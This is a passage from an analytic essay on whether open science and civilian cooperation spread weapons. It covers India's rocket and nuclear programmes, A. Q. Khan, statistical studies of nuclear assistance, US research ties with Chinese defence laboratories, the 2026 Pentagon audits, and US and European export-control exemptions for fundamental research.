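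Kalam's claim that the SLV-3 was "100 percent indigenous" is no more believable than the blueprint story. Maharaj quotes C. R. Sathya, who worked on the upper stages, from a volume of engineers' recollections that the Indian space agency, ISRO, published in 2005. The casings of these stages were glass fibre wound into a pressure vessel and set in plastic. In 1971 Sathya's superiors sent him to Wallops Island to look at the Scout's upper stages, and he recalled that the visit "opened my eyes" to how strong such a casing could be. He also obtained a cut piece of a casing made by the American company Aerojet, which gave him clues about how to design the joints, the most critical part.

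Sathya's visit is good evidence that people learn things through contact that papers omit. A published report might give a casing's weight and the pressure it can withstand, but someone holding a cut piece can see how the manufacturer made the joint. The visit came six years after NASA had told Bhabha that technology transfer was a matter for the State Department.

NASA's training of Indian engineers to launch rockets is well documented, as are their access to unclassified reports on the Scout and the SLV-3's use of the same general layout. Maharaj thinks the engineers' time around the Scout played a key part in the choice of design. The claim that India had the Scout's blueprints is inferred from the resemblance between the two rockets. A government can stop leaks of blueprints by enforcing its existing rules, but to stop India from learning what it is known to have learned, the United States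 would have had to classify a rocket meant for scientific satellites and keep foreign visitors away from it.

### A launcher becomes a missile

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all turned ballistic missiles into satellite launchers. India turned a satellite launcher into a ballistic missile, as Speier (2006) points out in *U.S. Space Aid to India*. Kalam moved to the defence research organisation, where he led an integrated missile programme that began in 1983. On 22 May 1989 the organisation tested the Agni, which flew about 1,000 kilometres. According to Milhollin, its designers meant it to carry one tonne for 2,400 kilometres, several times the range at which the Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest limits begin.

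The Agni used the first stage of the SLV-3 as its own. Milhollin noted that both stages carried nine tonnes of solid propellant and that India had no other booster close to that size, and Indian and foreign sources said the same after the test. Speier and Maharaj also trace the Agni to the SLV-3, and the link is about as well established as any in the literature on how weapons spread.

The origin of the Agni's guidance system is less certain. From 1976 West Germany's aerospace agency worked with India on guidance for scientific payloads, and they later developed an on-board computer around a Motorola microprocessor. Milhollin compared the annual reports of that project with those of India's own rocket programme and found the same type of processor and similar stages of work in the same years. India had not described the Agni's guidance system, but its engineers had apparently studied only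 one design of this kind, and Milhollin concluded that the system was German engineering. That is a reasonable inference from the timetables, but nobody outside India had examined the missile's computer.

It is also unclear when anyone in the space programme first considered building a missile. Sarabhai kept civilian rocketry apart from defence work, partly, Maharaj suggests, because he feared that foreign partners would stop helping. Sarabhai died in December 1971, and in July 1972 Y. J. Rao, the SLV-3's project manager, wrote a feasibility study of ballistic missiles using the SLV-3's booster. This was eight years before the launcher first reached orbit. In 1974 Satish Dhawan, who then ran ISRO, told a member of parliament that the agency could produce an intermediate-range missile if the government wanted one. Yet according to a work cited in *India's emerging space assets and nuclear-weapons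 capabilities*, Sarabhai and Dhawan consistently opposed military uses of the SLV-3. These accounts are compatible, since Dhawan could have known that the rocket could be turned into a missile and still opposed doing so.

The Agni missile is weak evidence that openness spreads conventional weapons. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi said it was not a nuclear weapons system and would give India the option of delivering non-nuclear weapons precisely over long distances. Milhollin replied that no country had ever paid for long-range missiles simply to deliver conventional bombs. He was right about the Agni's main purpose, as India has since made the Agni family a mainstay of its nuclear forces. The case shows that civilian rocketry contributed to a nuclear delivery system, but much less can be inferred from it about tanks, radars or fighter aircraft.

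### The Canadian reactor and the 1974 test

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1960. It burned natural uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. An atom of uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron turns within days into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb.

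CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat at full power. A reactor of this type makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so 200 days a year at full power would yield around 7 kilograms annually, somewhat more than the Nagasaki bomb contained.

India still had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. It built a plant for this at Trombay in the early 1960s, using a chemical process that Western scientists had described openly in the 1950s. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. According to Milhollin, India had imported the reactor and the heavy water under guarantees of peaceful use. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied having broken any promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

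The foreign contribution is much easier to identify here than in the rocket programme, because the plutonium came from one reactor, CIRUS. India's next large reactor of this kind, the home-built Dhruva, did not start up until 1985, eleven years after the test. India would surely have moved faster without CIRUS, so CIRUS may have brought the test forward by less than eleven years, but probably by several.

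A Canadian refusal would not necessarily have prevented this. Several Western countries were eager to sell or give away reactors in the 1950s, and India could have asked another. The more serious mistake was to hand over a source of plutonium in exchange for a promise, without any right to inspect how India used it.

### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

Pakistan's bomb programme also drew on European civilian industry, but in large part through theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in West Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium. In 1972 he joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company set up to enrich uranium for power stations.

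Urenco used gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving more of the useful uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands together. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators pass the gas through more stages. The rotors are extremely hard to build because a small flaw will tear one apart at full speed.

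A. Q. Khan's employer let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo and asked him to help translate secret German design documents. In 1974, after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

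Khan studied openly and legally, like thousands of other foreign students. The centrifuge designs were already secret, so a ban on publishing centrifuge research would not have protected them. The Dutch authorities could have stopped him by restricting which employees saw classified documents. They could also have acted on warnings from a colleague who suspected him.

Even so, the theft depended on his training as a metallurgist, which helped him judge which drawings mattered. The drawings in turn saved him many years of experiments. Pakistan also bought large numbers of components and special steel tubes from European firms, some of which sold them legally because their governments did not yet control those items. Even with this help, Pakistan did not produce uranium suitable for weapons until the early 1980s.

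China's missile programme, by comparison, gained from foreign study without any theft of this kind. Qian Xuesen studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where American engineers did advanced rocket research. In 1950 the American authorities accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he decided to return to China, they kept him under house arrest for about five years, then let him leave in 1955. Within months he proposed a national missile programme, which he later led. Siddiqi notes that two more of its leading engineers had studied at MIT.

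The United States trained the people who built China's missiles, but Siddiqi also describes Soviet help as indispensable to the first production runs, since the Soviet Union sent both advisers and complete rockets to copy. The United States had also employed Qian on its own military research for years before it drove him out. A rule against foreign students would have deprived it of that work.

### Do countries that receive nuclear help build more bombs?

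India and Pakistan are well known because both built a bomb, so they cannot show how often civilian help leads to a weapon. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers had thought innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists or providing a research reactor.

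The finding about completed bombs needs some caution because only seven countries built their first bomb between 1950 and 2000: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could change the result. More countries have started a weapons programme than have finished one, so Fuhrmann's result about programmes has more data behind it.

The main dispute is whether civilian cooperation causes governments to start weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, because they let it acquire useful equipment for an apparently peaceful purpose. Cooperation would then come before the weapons programme without having caused the decision to start it. Researchers can compare countries of similar wealth, industry and security, but they cannot easily measure what a leader privately wanted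 ten years before anyone discovered the programme.

Suppliers also choose their partners selectively. In a separate study, Fuhrmann argued that states give nuclear help to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier is a democracy, other democracies. An enemy of the supplier's enemy has at least one dangerous rival, and so has its own motive for wanting a bomb. That rivalry could explain some of the apparent effect of cooperation. Statisticians can adjust for it by counting past military clashes, but the count may miss threats that worry a government and have not yet led to fighting.

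Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help that does not depend so directly on such friendships. Besides its inspections, the IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme, which Brown and Kaplow describe as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, were more likely to pursue weapons. (The agency also supports a great deal of work in medicine and farming, which has much less to do with bombs.)

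Brown and Kaplow used IAEA projects, so a supplier's strategic interests are less likely to explain their result. The recipient's own interests still might, because governments propose the projects themselves. A government considering a bomb would be more likely to ask for help with uranium than with cancer treatment. The result is therefore better evidence that fuel-cycle requests are a warning sign than that the projects make governments want a weapon.

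Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's research on nuclear exports attributes the danger to a narrower class of help, including bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If Kroenig is right, a government can allow most training and reactors as long as it refuses these few things. CIRUS is a problem for this view because Canada supplied a research reactor and India managed the separation plant largely on its own.

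Nicholas Miller made a broader challenge in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more technically able to build a bomb, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to doing so. Other governments watch such a country more closely and are more likely to discover a secret weapons effort. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

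Miller and Fuhrmann are partly answering different questions, because civilian nuclear help can raise the average risk of a weapons programme and still rarely lead to a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without such help has a 0.3 percent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and that help triples this to 0.9 percent. Over thirty years the chance rises from about 9 percent to about 24 percent. A supplier should take that increase seriously, even though about three-quarters of the countries it helped would not start a programme in that time.

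### Why similar help had different results

Pakistan received much the same help with rockets as India, but only India made the investment that turned this help into a satellite launcher. According to the Wisconsin Project, NASA launched Pakistan's first sounding rocket in 1962, trained its engineers at Wallops Island and kept launching rockets there until 1970. Pakistan did not build a satellite launcher in the following two decades, and later relied heavily on China for missile technology. India, meanwhile, recruited engineers with foreign doctorates, built its own propellant plant and paid hundreds of people to work on one rocket for a decade.

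Khan's network sold Libya centrifuge parts and a bomb design, which was more than Khan had taken from the Netherlands. But Libya had too few engineers to use them. When it gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in boxes.

Cooperation can even slow a weapons programme. Hymans (2011) argued this using the case of Yugoslavia, which wanted a nuclear weapon under Tito but never got one. A developing country has few nuclear scientists. If they train and make friends abroad, they can leave when politicians run the project badly, and the programme may lose more from their departure than it gained from foreign equipment. This probably applies best to badly run programmes. India's rocket engineers also had foreign degrees and friends, but many came home because Sarabhai offered them interesting work.

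Foreign help has mattered most when it supplied something specific that a capable recipient lacked. India had chemists who could separate plutonium but had no plutonium until the CIRUS reactor produced some, and Pakistan had money and a determined government but no centrifuge design. NASA's lessons in launching sounding rockets were less close to what a missile builder lacked, and India could probably have got similar lessons from France.

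A programme's gaps also change as it advances, so it is hard to judge the risk of a visit from its subject alone. In 1963 nobody at Thumba was making a glass-fibre rocket casing, so an Indian engineer who looked inside the Scout's upper stages would have learned little of practical use. By 1971 Sathya was trying to build one and knew what to look for.

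## Joint research with Chinese military laboratories, measured

Historians can trace Sathya's time at Wallops Island because India's space agency published its engineers' recollections decades later. Nobody has similar records of today's joint work between American and Chinese scientists, so analysts count published papers instead. Publication databases list each author's employer, so analysts can search for papers co-written by researchers at American universities and researchers at Chinese military laboratories.

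### How the largest count works

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit that wants tighter limits on research with China. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, started with over 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected to be defence laboratories. They collected each one's Chinese and English names, then searched for papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 with at least one author at one of these laboratories and at least one at an American institution. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, because two people on so long a list may not have really worked together. They also checked whether the Chinese government designates each laboratory as a defence laboratory.

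Stoff and colleagues ended up with 1,793 papers and 45 laboratories. In 313 of the papers, about one in six, the authors credited a US federal agency with funding. Stoff and colleagues looked up those grants in a public database of federal spending and found that they totaled $943.5 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly pays for basic science, awarded 72 percent of that money.

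They had expected the number of papers to drop by 2024, after five years of government warnings and compulsory training for researchers. The number fell only modestly that year, and papers appeared at about the same rate in the first seven months of 2025.

Four Chinese laboratories account for 37 percent of the papers. Three of them develop materials, largely for military aircraft and missiles, and the fourth belongs to an institute that simulates nuclear weapons. Among American institutions, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, has the most papers, with 88, and one professor of materials science co-wrote 54 of them.

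An American scientist could easily miss that a partner was a defence laboratory. Only two of the 45 laboratories have "defence" in any version of their English names. A photograph of the sign outside a radar laboratory at Xidian University shows "national defence" in the Chinese name but not in the English one below it.

The laboratory with the most papers, 285, is the hardest to classify. It works on powder metallurgy (making metal parts from powders) at Central South University, and the Chinese government does not seem to acknowledge it publicly as a defence laboratory. Stoff and colleagues included it because its website in 2019 mentioned materials for "strategic weapons", its director has worked on military-funded research, and a 2018 Chinese article identified it as a national defence laboratory. This is good evidence that the laboratory works for the military, but weaker evidence that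 it is officially designated as a defence laboratory, which was the study's test. Without this laboratory, the total would be roughly 1,500 papers, and the number crediting federal money would fall by about a quarter.

### What the $943.5 million measures

The funding total reported by Stoff and colleagues can overstate the money spent on joint papers, because they counted the full value of each grant acknowledged in a paper, however little of it had paid for that paper. If a $20 million research centre supports 500 papers and one of them has a co-author at a Chinese defence laboratory, this method counts the full $20 million, whereas an even split would assign $40,000 to that paper.

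Many of the NSF grants in the total are for large centres and shared facilities of this kind. They average almost $4 million per paper crediting the NSF. The individual project grants the study describes are often much smaller, such as $270,000 for research on car radar.

Stoff and colleagues recognized the problem elsewhere. They left out $247 billion in contracts for running Energy Department facilities because including it would have been misleading. They also left out an Air Force fellowship programme worth about $70 million that one paper cited. The same reasoning should have led them to discount the NSF centres.

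They argue that their total is too low because some authors do not name their funders and some grant records were missing. They are probably right if the total is meant to cover the full value of every grant whose holders published with these laboratories. But the total is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of what American taxpayers spent on the joint research itself.

### Other counts, and a missing total

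The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party looked only at papers that credited the Pentagon and had a Chinese co-author. In just over half of them, more than 700 papers, the Chinese partner had ties to China's defence research and industry.

The figure of one half covers only papers that the committee had already selected for having Chinese partners, so it does not describe the rest of Pentagon-funded research. The committee also defined a defence partner broadly, including universities that China's defence-industry regulator helps to run. Stoff and colleagues put the number of civilian universities in that position at 58 or more.

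In August 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, published *The Global Footprint of China's Defense Labs*, which covers contacts rather than papers. It lists 131 instances of contact between Chinese defence laboratories and institutions in the United States, Europe, Australia, Japan and elsewhere, ranging from visits and conferences to training agreements and long-term cooperation. Its author found them incidentally while compiling a directory of 98 laboratories, so the total doesn't show whether such contact is common or growing. The list is still useful because people can pick up tacit knowledge more easily through visits and training than by exchanging drafts.

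| Count | Chinese partners included | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoff and colleagues | 45 defence laboratories | January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 papers |
| Stoff's earlier count for Congress | Institutions that belong to the military or support defence research | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 27,000 papers |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Institutions tied to defence research and industry, on Pentagon-supported papers only | June 2023 to June 2025 | Over 700 papers |
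| China Aerospace Studies Institute | Defence laboratories, in contact with any foreign country | No fixed period | 131 contacts |

Whether these numbers are large depends partly on how many papers American and Chinese scientists write together, which is tens of thousands a year. If the total were 50,000 a year, then over the years each count covers, Stoff and colleagues' 1,793 papers would be about half of 1 percent of joint papers, and the 27,000 in the earlier count would be about 9 percent. The military share of US-Chinese science can therefore look marginal or substantial, depending on which institutions an analyst calls military.

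### Contact and transfer

A joint paper shows that two groups were in contact, but not which group learned from the other or whether either learned anything that would help to build a weapon. Stoff and colleagues themselves call publication data "a crude measure" that reveals little about the nature of a collaboration. They did not assess any technical advances, and they accuse nobody of breaking the law.

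They tried to make up for this by examining some papers individually, and the results vary a great deal. In July 2024 a researcher at Dartmouth College published a study of a new alloy with scientists from the powder metallurgy laboratory and a Chinese naval research institute. China appears to have paid for the research and hosted most of it, so the Dartmouth researcher may have learned as much as the Chinese scientists did.

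The car radar grant went to a project at the University of Florida. A professor there and three researchers from the Xidian radar laboratory wrote a paper on detecting targets. One of the Chinese grants behind the paper was for radar that works despite deception jamming, in which an aircraft sends false signals to an enemy's radar. Stoff and colleagues conclude that the American research "is being used to enhance" Chinese military radar. The jamming grant is good evidence of what the Chinese side wanted, but Stoff and colleagues do not identify a radar that the research improved.

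Other papers are harder to defend. A 2019 paper from the University of New Mexico described a type of magnetron (a device that generates microwaves) meant for extremely powerful pulses. The US Navy had given about $400,000 for the work because it wants microwave weapons to use against drones and other electronic threats. The co-authors came from several Chinese institutions, including an official defence laboratory for high-power microwaves. Both governments were paying for the research with a military use in mind.

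The best evidence that skills reached China comes from the University of Idaho, where a chemistry group developed new explosives and germ-killing compounds with Pentagon funding. Two Chinese chemists worked there for six or seven years, then took posts at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which houses a defence laboratory for explosion science. One has since worked on a project whose title the institute partly conceals. Stoff and colleagues take this as a sign that the project is classified.

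A chemist who spends six years in a laboratory learns a good deal that is never published. Stoff and colleagues discuss only three papers from the Idaho group, while Tennessee accounts for 88 of the total. Ranking universities by number of papers can therefore put one that exchanged drafts by email above one that trained people for years.

Even in the Idaho case, it is unclear what China would have done otherwise. China has its own explosives chemists, and the two who returned might have trained under them or in a third country. Counting papers cannot resolve this, because it covers only the collaborations that happened.

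### An alloy laboratory in Shanghai

Kharon, a company that researches security and sanctions risks, reconstructed one laboratory's history in much more detail, using Chinese journals, patents, procurement filings and company records. The laboratory belongs to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and specializes in light alloys. Its director, Ding Wenjiang, tested aluminium alloys for torpedo casings in the 1980s. Later, while helping German carmakers set up production in China, he came across magnesium alloys, which are lighter, and switched the whole research programme to them.

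In 2005 the university and the University of Michigan announced a joint engineering institute. Several months later Ding became chief scientist of a military project on magnesium alloys for future weapons. In 2008 General Motors began a $4 million research partnership with the laboratory, partly on lightweight materials.

Then, in 2011, defence officials asked the laboratory for structural parts for a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Wu Guohua, a senior scientist there, recalled that military observers followed the researchers around and eventually required daily progress reports. By Wu's account, more than 100 people worked on the parts and cut over 100 kilograms from the original design, which contributed to a successful test flight in early 2014. Ding and Wu later wrote that the laboratory had also produced components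 for a helicopter, an anti-tank missile, an air-defence system and an anti-ship missile. Most of these are conventional weapons, so the case is more relevant than the Agni to the claim that open science spreads such weapons.

Kharon shows convincingly that the same people worked with Western partners and made missile parts, without telling those partners about the military work. But it does not trace any alloy, casting method or measurement from Michigan or General Motors to a missile. A stronger link would be, for example, an engineer who trained at the joint institute and then joined the glide-vehicle team, or a process that the laboratory used first for General Motors and later on the wings.

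There are some reasons to suspect a link. Cameron Tracy, a materials scientist and security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kharon that Michigan was probably the leading American centre for magnesium alloys. Carmakers and missile designers both want strong, light metal. Years after the test, Wu said that China still lagged behind Western countries in magnesium research, so the laboratory had something to learn.

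But the laboratory's director was doing defence work long before the Michigan partnership. The joint institute began with mechanical, electrical and computer engineering, and added materials science only later. Kharon also describes fuel-cell research with the American government's Argonne National Laboratory, but the paper on that work appeared in 2018, four years after the test flight. A hundred people working under daily military supervision could have achieved a lot without foreign help.

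The earliest foreign contact, with the German carmakers, probably mattered most because it gave Ding the subject. It was ordinary industrial business, and a ban on joint research with military laboratories would not have prevented it.

Jeffrey Stoff, the CRSI study's lead author, told Kharon that China's hypersonic programme had "heavily relied on international collaboration". The Shanghai case supports only a narrower point, that an American university can work for years with an institution that makes weapons, apparently without knowing it. That is a good reason to vet partners, even if nobody can say how much this partnership contributed.

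### The Pentagon's list and the audits

Michigan ended the joint institute in January 2025, after months of pressure from Congress. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is now one of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran named in *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) released in July 2026. Section 1286 is part of the defence law for fiscal 2019. According to the document, from fiscal 2026 the department may not fund fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication, if it involves collaboration with a listed institution or the use of its equipment.

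This rule binds only the Pentagon, not the NSF, which provided most of the money in CRSI's total. Stoff and colleagues found just one other federal restriction of this kind, which bars scientists with NASA funding from working one-to-one with most Chinese institutions. Otherwise, the general exemption of basic research from export control could cover the projects they counted.

The list also only partly matches CRSI's count. It names Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the nuclear weapons institute, which house three of the four laboratories with the most American co-authors. It omits the fourth, Central South University's powder metallurgy laboratory, which has the most of all. But it names the university's laboratory for lightweight structural materials, which shares some staff with the powder metallurgy laboratory. An American professor who wanted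 to follow the rule would have to find out which of the two laboratories a Chinese colleague was working for.

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American institutions to review their ties with listed organizations and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres that most American universities have closed. The 30 institutions had until the end of the month to report what sensitive research they might have exposed and which partnerships they would end. Those that failed to comply could lose future federal research money.

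The department did not name the 30 institutions, but an official gave the names to the trade publication MeriTalk. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* names the University of Delaware and Penn State, second and third in CRSI's count, but not Tennessee, which came first, or Georgia Tech and Princeton, which came fourth and fifth. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had not explained how it chose the 30. Tennessee's main partner was the powder metallurgy laboratory, so the university's absence may simply reflect the gap in the list.

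The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026), the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", or about three per university, and all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions. Some of these actions were precautionary breaks with organizations not on the list, but the reports did not count them separately. The announcement did not indicate that any university would lose funding.

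The audits show that universities will cut ties quickly when their funding is at risk. But the published figures cannot be used to estimate how much military research the cuts affected, because ending an active project on missile materials and cancelling a dormant student exchange could each count as one action.

### The SAFE Research Act and its opponents

Stoff and colleagues want Congress to go further by passing the SAFE Research Act, a bill by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It would deny federal science funding to researchers and institutions that collaborate with certain organizations controlled by foreign adversaries, with waivers for exceptional cases. Unlike the Section 1286 rule, it would cover the NSF and other civilian agencies. The House passed the bill in September 2025, but it had not become law by February 2026,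 when CRSI published its study.

Faculty members from more than 200 American universities opposed the bill, according to Kharon. They called it too broad and vague and warned that it would make the United States less attractive to talented scientists.

University leaders had a different complaint about the audits. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), she also said that the council had helped draw up the first version of the list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research with the institutions on it. She feared that the government would now hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

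The worry about old agreements is fair, but CRSI's figures are evidence against the claim that universities had already dealt with the problem. CRSI's 45 laboratories are not the same as the institutions on the list, so the claim and the figures could both be partly right. Still, the NSF pays a group of 11 universities to help others with research security, and six of them had each published at least ten papers with the 45 laboratories. These universities should have been better placed than most to recognize such partners.

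Australian universities appear in the Air Force catalogue too. The University of Sydney told The Nightly that its researchers comply with the law and that it would review the findings. The Nightly also quoted someone who doubted that the contacts amounted to a national emergency.

Chinese responses deny that the exchanges are a security matter. The Chinese Embassy in Washington objected to the politicization of "normal scientific, educational, and academic exchanges". *Research Cooperation Threatens National Security?* (Tang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the audits as a crackdown aimed mainly at China and noted that 88 of the 130 listed institutions are Chinese. That proportion alone does not show unfairness, since many of the 88 are military academies, but the complaint is stronger for the large general universities on the list, such as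 Fudan and Sun Yat-sen.

Stoff and colleagues argue that limits on collaboration still matter when the research gets published, because China would hardly send hundreds of thousands of students abroad if reading were enough. Collins's study of the laser supports this argument, but it also implies that the government should care less about how many papers a university publishes than about who works in its laboratories and for how long.

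They also doubt that the United States gains from these partnerships, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon learns anything useful from them. That is a reasonable standard, but their own claim that Chinese defence laboratories "are directly benefiting" does not meet it either. As Stoff and colleagues point out, grant agencies do not monitor whom their recipients work with afterwards, so the government has not collected the information needed to show who benefits.

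Since 2024, Canada has tried a narrower rule, refusing federal grants only if the research is both in a field the government has named as sensitive and involves a listed institution from China, Russia or Iran. A Canadian university can therefore get a grant to study medieval history with a listed university, but not to work with it on hypersonic materials. This partly answers the objection that such bans are too broad, although officials still have to decide which fields are sensitive.

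## The legal exemption for basic research

Many of the joint papers that Stoff and colleagues counted probably needed no export licence, even where their subject appears on a control list. American law exempts research whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, states in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that this exemption covers a large part of academic research. European law also has an exemption, but it depends on what the research is for, so some projects that are exempt in the United States would need a licence in Europe.

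### From the Corson report to the present rule

By 1982 some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build better weapons. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation paid for a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), confirmed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology and had given some of its exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But the panel found that very little of the technology had come through universities or open publication. Its main worry about universities was that visitors could gain know-how by working on a project for a long time.

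The Corson panel recommended that the government leave university research alone unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It was developing quickly, and the step from basic science to application was short.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
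- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The panel expected few projects to meet all four criteria. For projects that met them but did not need to be secret, it proposed modest contract terms. The government could keep nationals of certain countries off the project and take up to 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but could not order changes. The panel did not want export control law used for this purpose. It was also unimpressed by the official list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages and was partly classified, so some of its intended users could not read it.

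In September 1985, President Reagan made the panel's general approach official policy by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that considers a federally funded project too sensitive for this should classify the work, preferably before awarding the money.

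In *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon found a loophole in the directive. It permits restrictions on unclassified research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control laws are statutes. Later administrations kept the policy anyway. In a 2001 letter, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that it would remain in effect while the government reviewed its export rules, and it is still in force.

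The US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the present wording of its exemption in 2016, under the title *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The exemption covers research that scientists ordinarily publish, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern military items, contain a similar exemption. The word "fundamental" is misleading in both, because applied research, such as a project to build a better battery, can also qualify.

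### Purpose in Europe, openness in America

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists exempt "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain", and the European Union uses the same definitions. Charatsis quotes both definitions in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Information is in the public domain once someone has made it available with no restriction on its further spread other than copyright.

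The United States also belongs to Wassenaar but exempts more applied research than the European wording does. However, the European definition of basic research does not mention publication, so a secret project could in principle qualify.

| Research on a listed technology | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, and the researchers are free to publish | Exempt | Exempt |
| Applied, and the researchers are free to publish | Exempt | Not exempt until the results are public |
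| Basic, but a sponsor can block publication | Not exempt | Exempt, on the wording |
| Already published | Exempt | Exempt |

The two systems also differ over manuscripts. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2018), information that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it already counts as published. In Europe, the public-domain exemption covers what someone "has" made available, so an author cannot rely on it to publish something for the first time.

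European officials have tried to define "basic" more precisely using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from the first observation of a principle to a working system. Projects at levels 1 and 2 are usually exempt, according to SIPRI. But each member state applies the EU rules itself, and Héau (2025) found in *The EU Research Security Initiative* that their practices vary enough that universities find the exemptions hard to interpret.

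### One project, step by step

Suppose a materials scientist at an American university wants to hire a doctoral student from China to help develop a ceramic coating for jet turbine blades.

The scientist has to check whether the control list covers the technology for making such coatings. If it doesn't, the project probably needs no licence, unless someone involved is under sanctions or intends a forbidden use.

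The scientist then has to ask whether the group means to publish and whether anyone could stop it. If the group is free to publish everything, its results fall outside the regulations, and the student can work on all of them. But the exemption covers only what the project produces. If an engine company lends the group a confidential manual for fundamental research, the manual remains controlled. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, reminds its staff that the exemption applies only to technical data, not equipment, so sending a coated blade to a colleague in Shanghai could still require a licence.

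The student's nationality matters for the manual because, under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada. Showing the manual to the student would likewise be an export to China, and the scientist would need to check whether that requires a licence. The EU also regulates technical assistance to residents of other countries who are temporarily in Europe, but only when the assistance is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in countries under an arms embargo.

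Finally, the end use matters even if the whole project is open. Americans, wherever they are, may not knowingly support certain weapons programmes without permission. Bloomfield and colleagues note that, for biological weapons, such support includes any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" their design. A scientist who learned that a visitor wanted help with a particular foreign weapon could not rely on the exemption just because they planned to publish.

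Now suppose the engine company offers to double the budget if it can approve the group's papers. Once the scientist signs, the group is no longer free to publish, its results become subject to the regulations, and discussing the week's measurements with the student may require a licence, even though the coating, the laboratory and the student are the same as before.

The group would keep the exemption if the company asked only for a short delay to file a patent, or for a chance to check that a paper did not reveal secrets it had shared with the group. Nor would the group lose the exemption because a government contract included a general reminder that officials may classify research. If the company gave up its veto, the group would regain the exemption.

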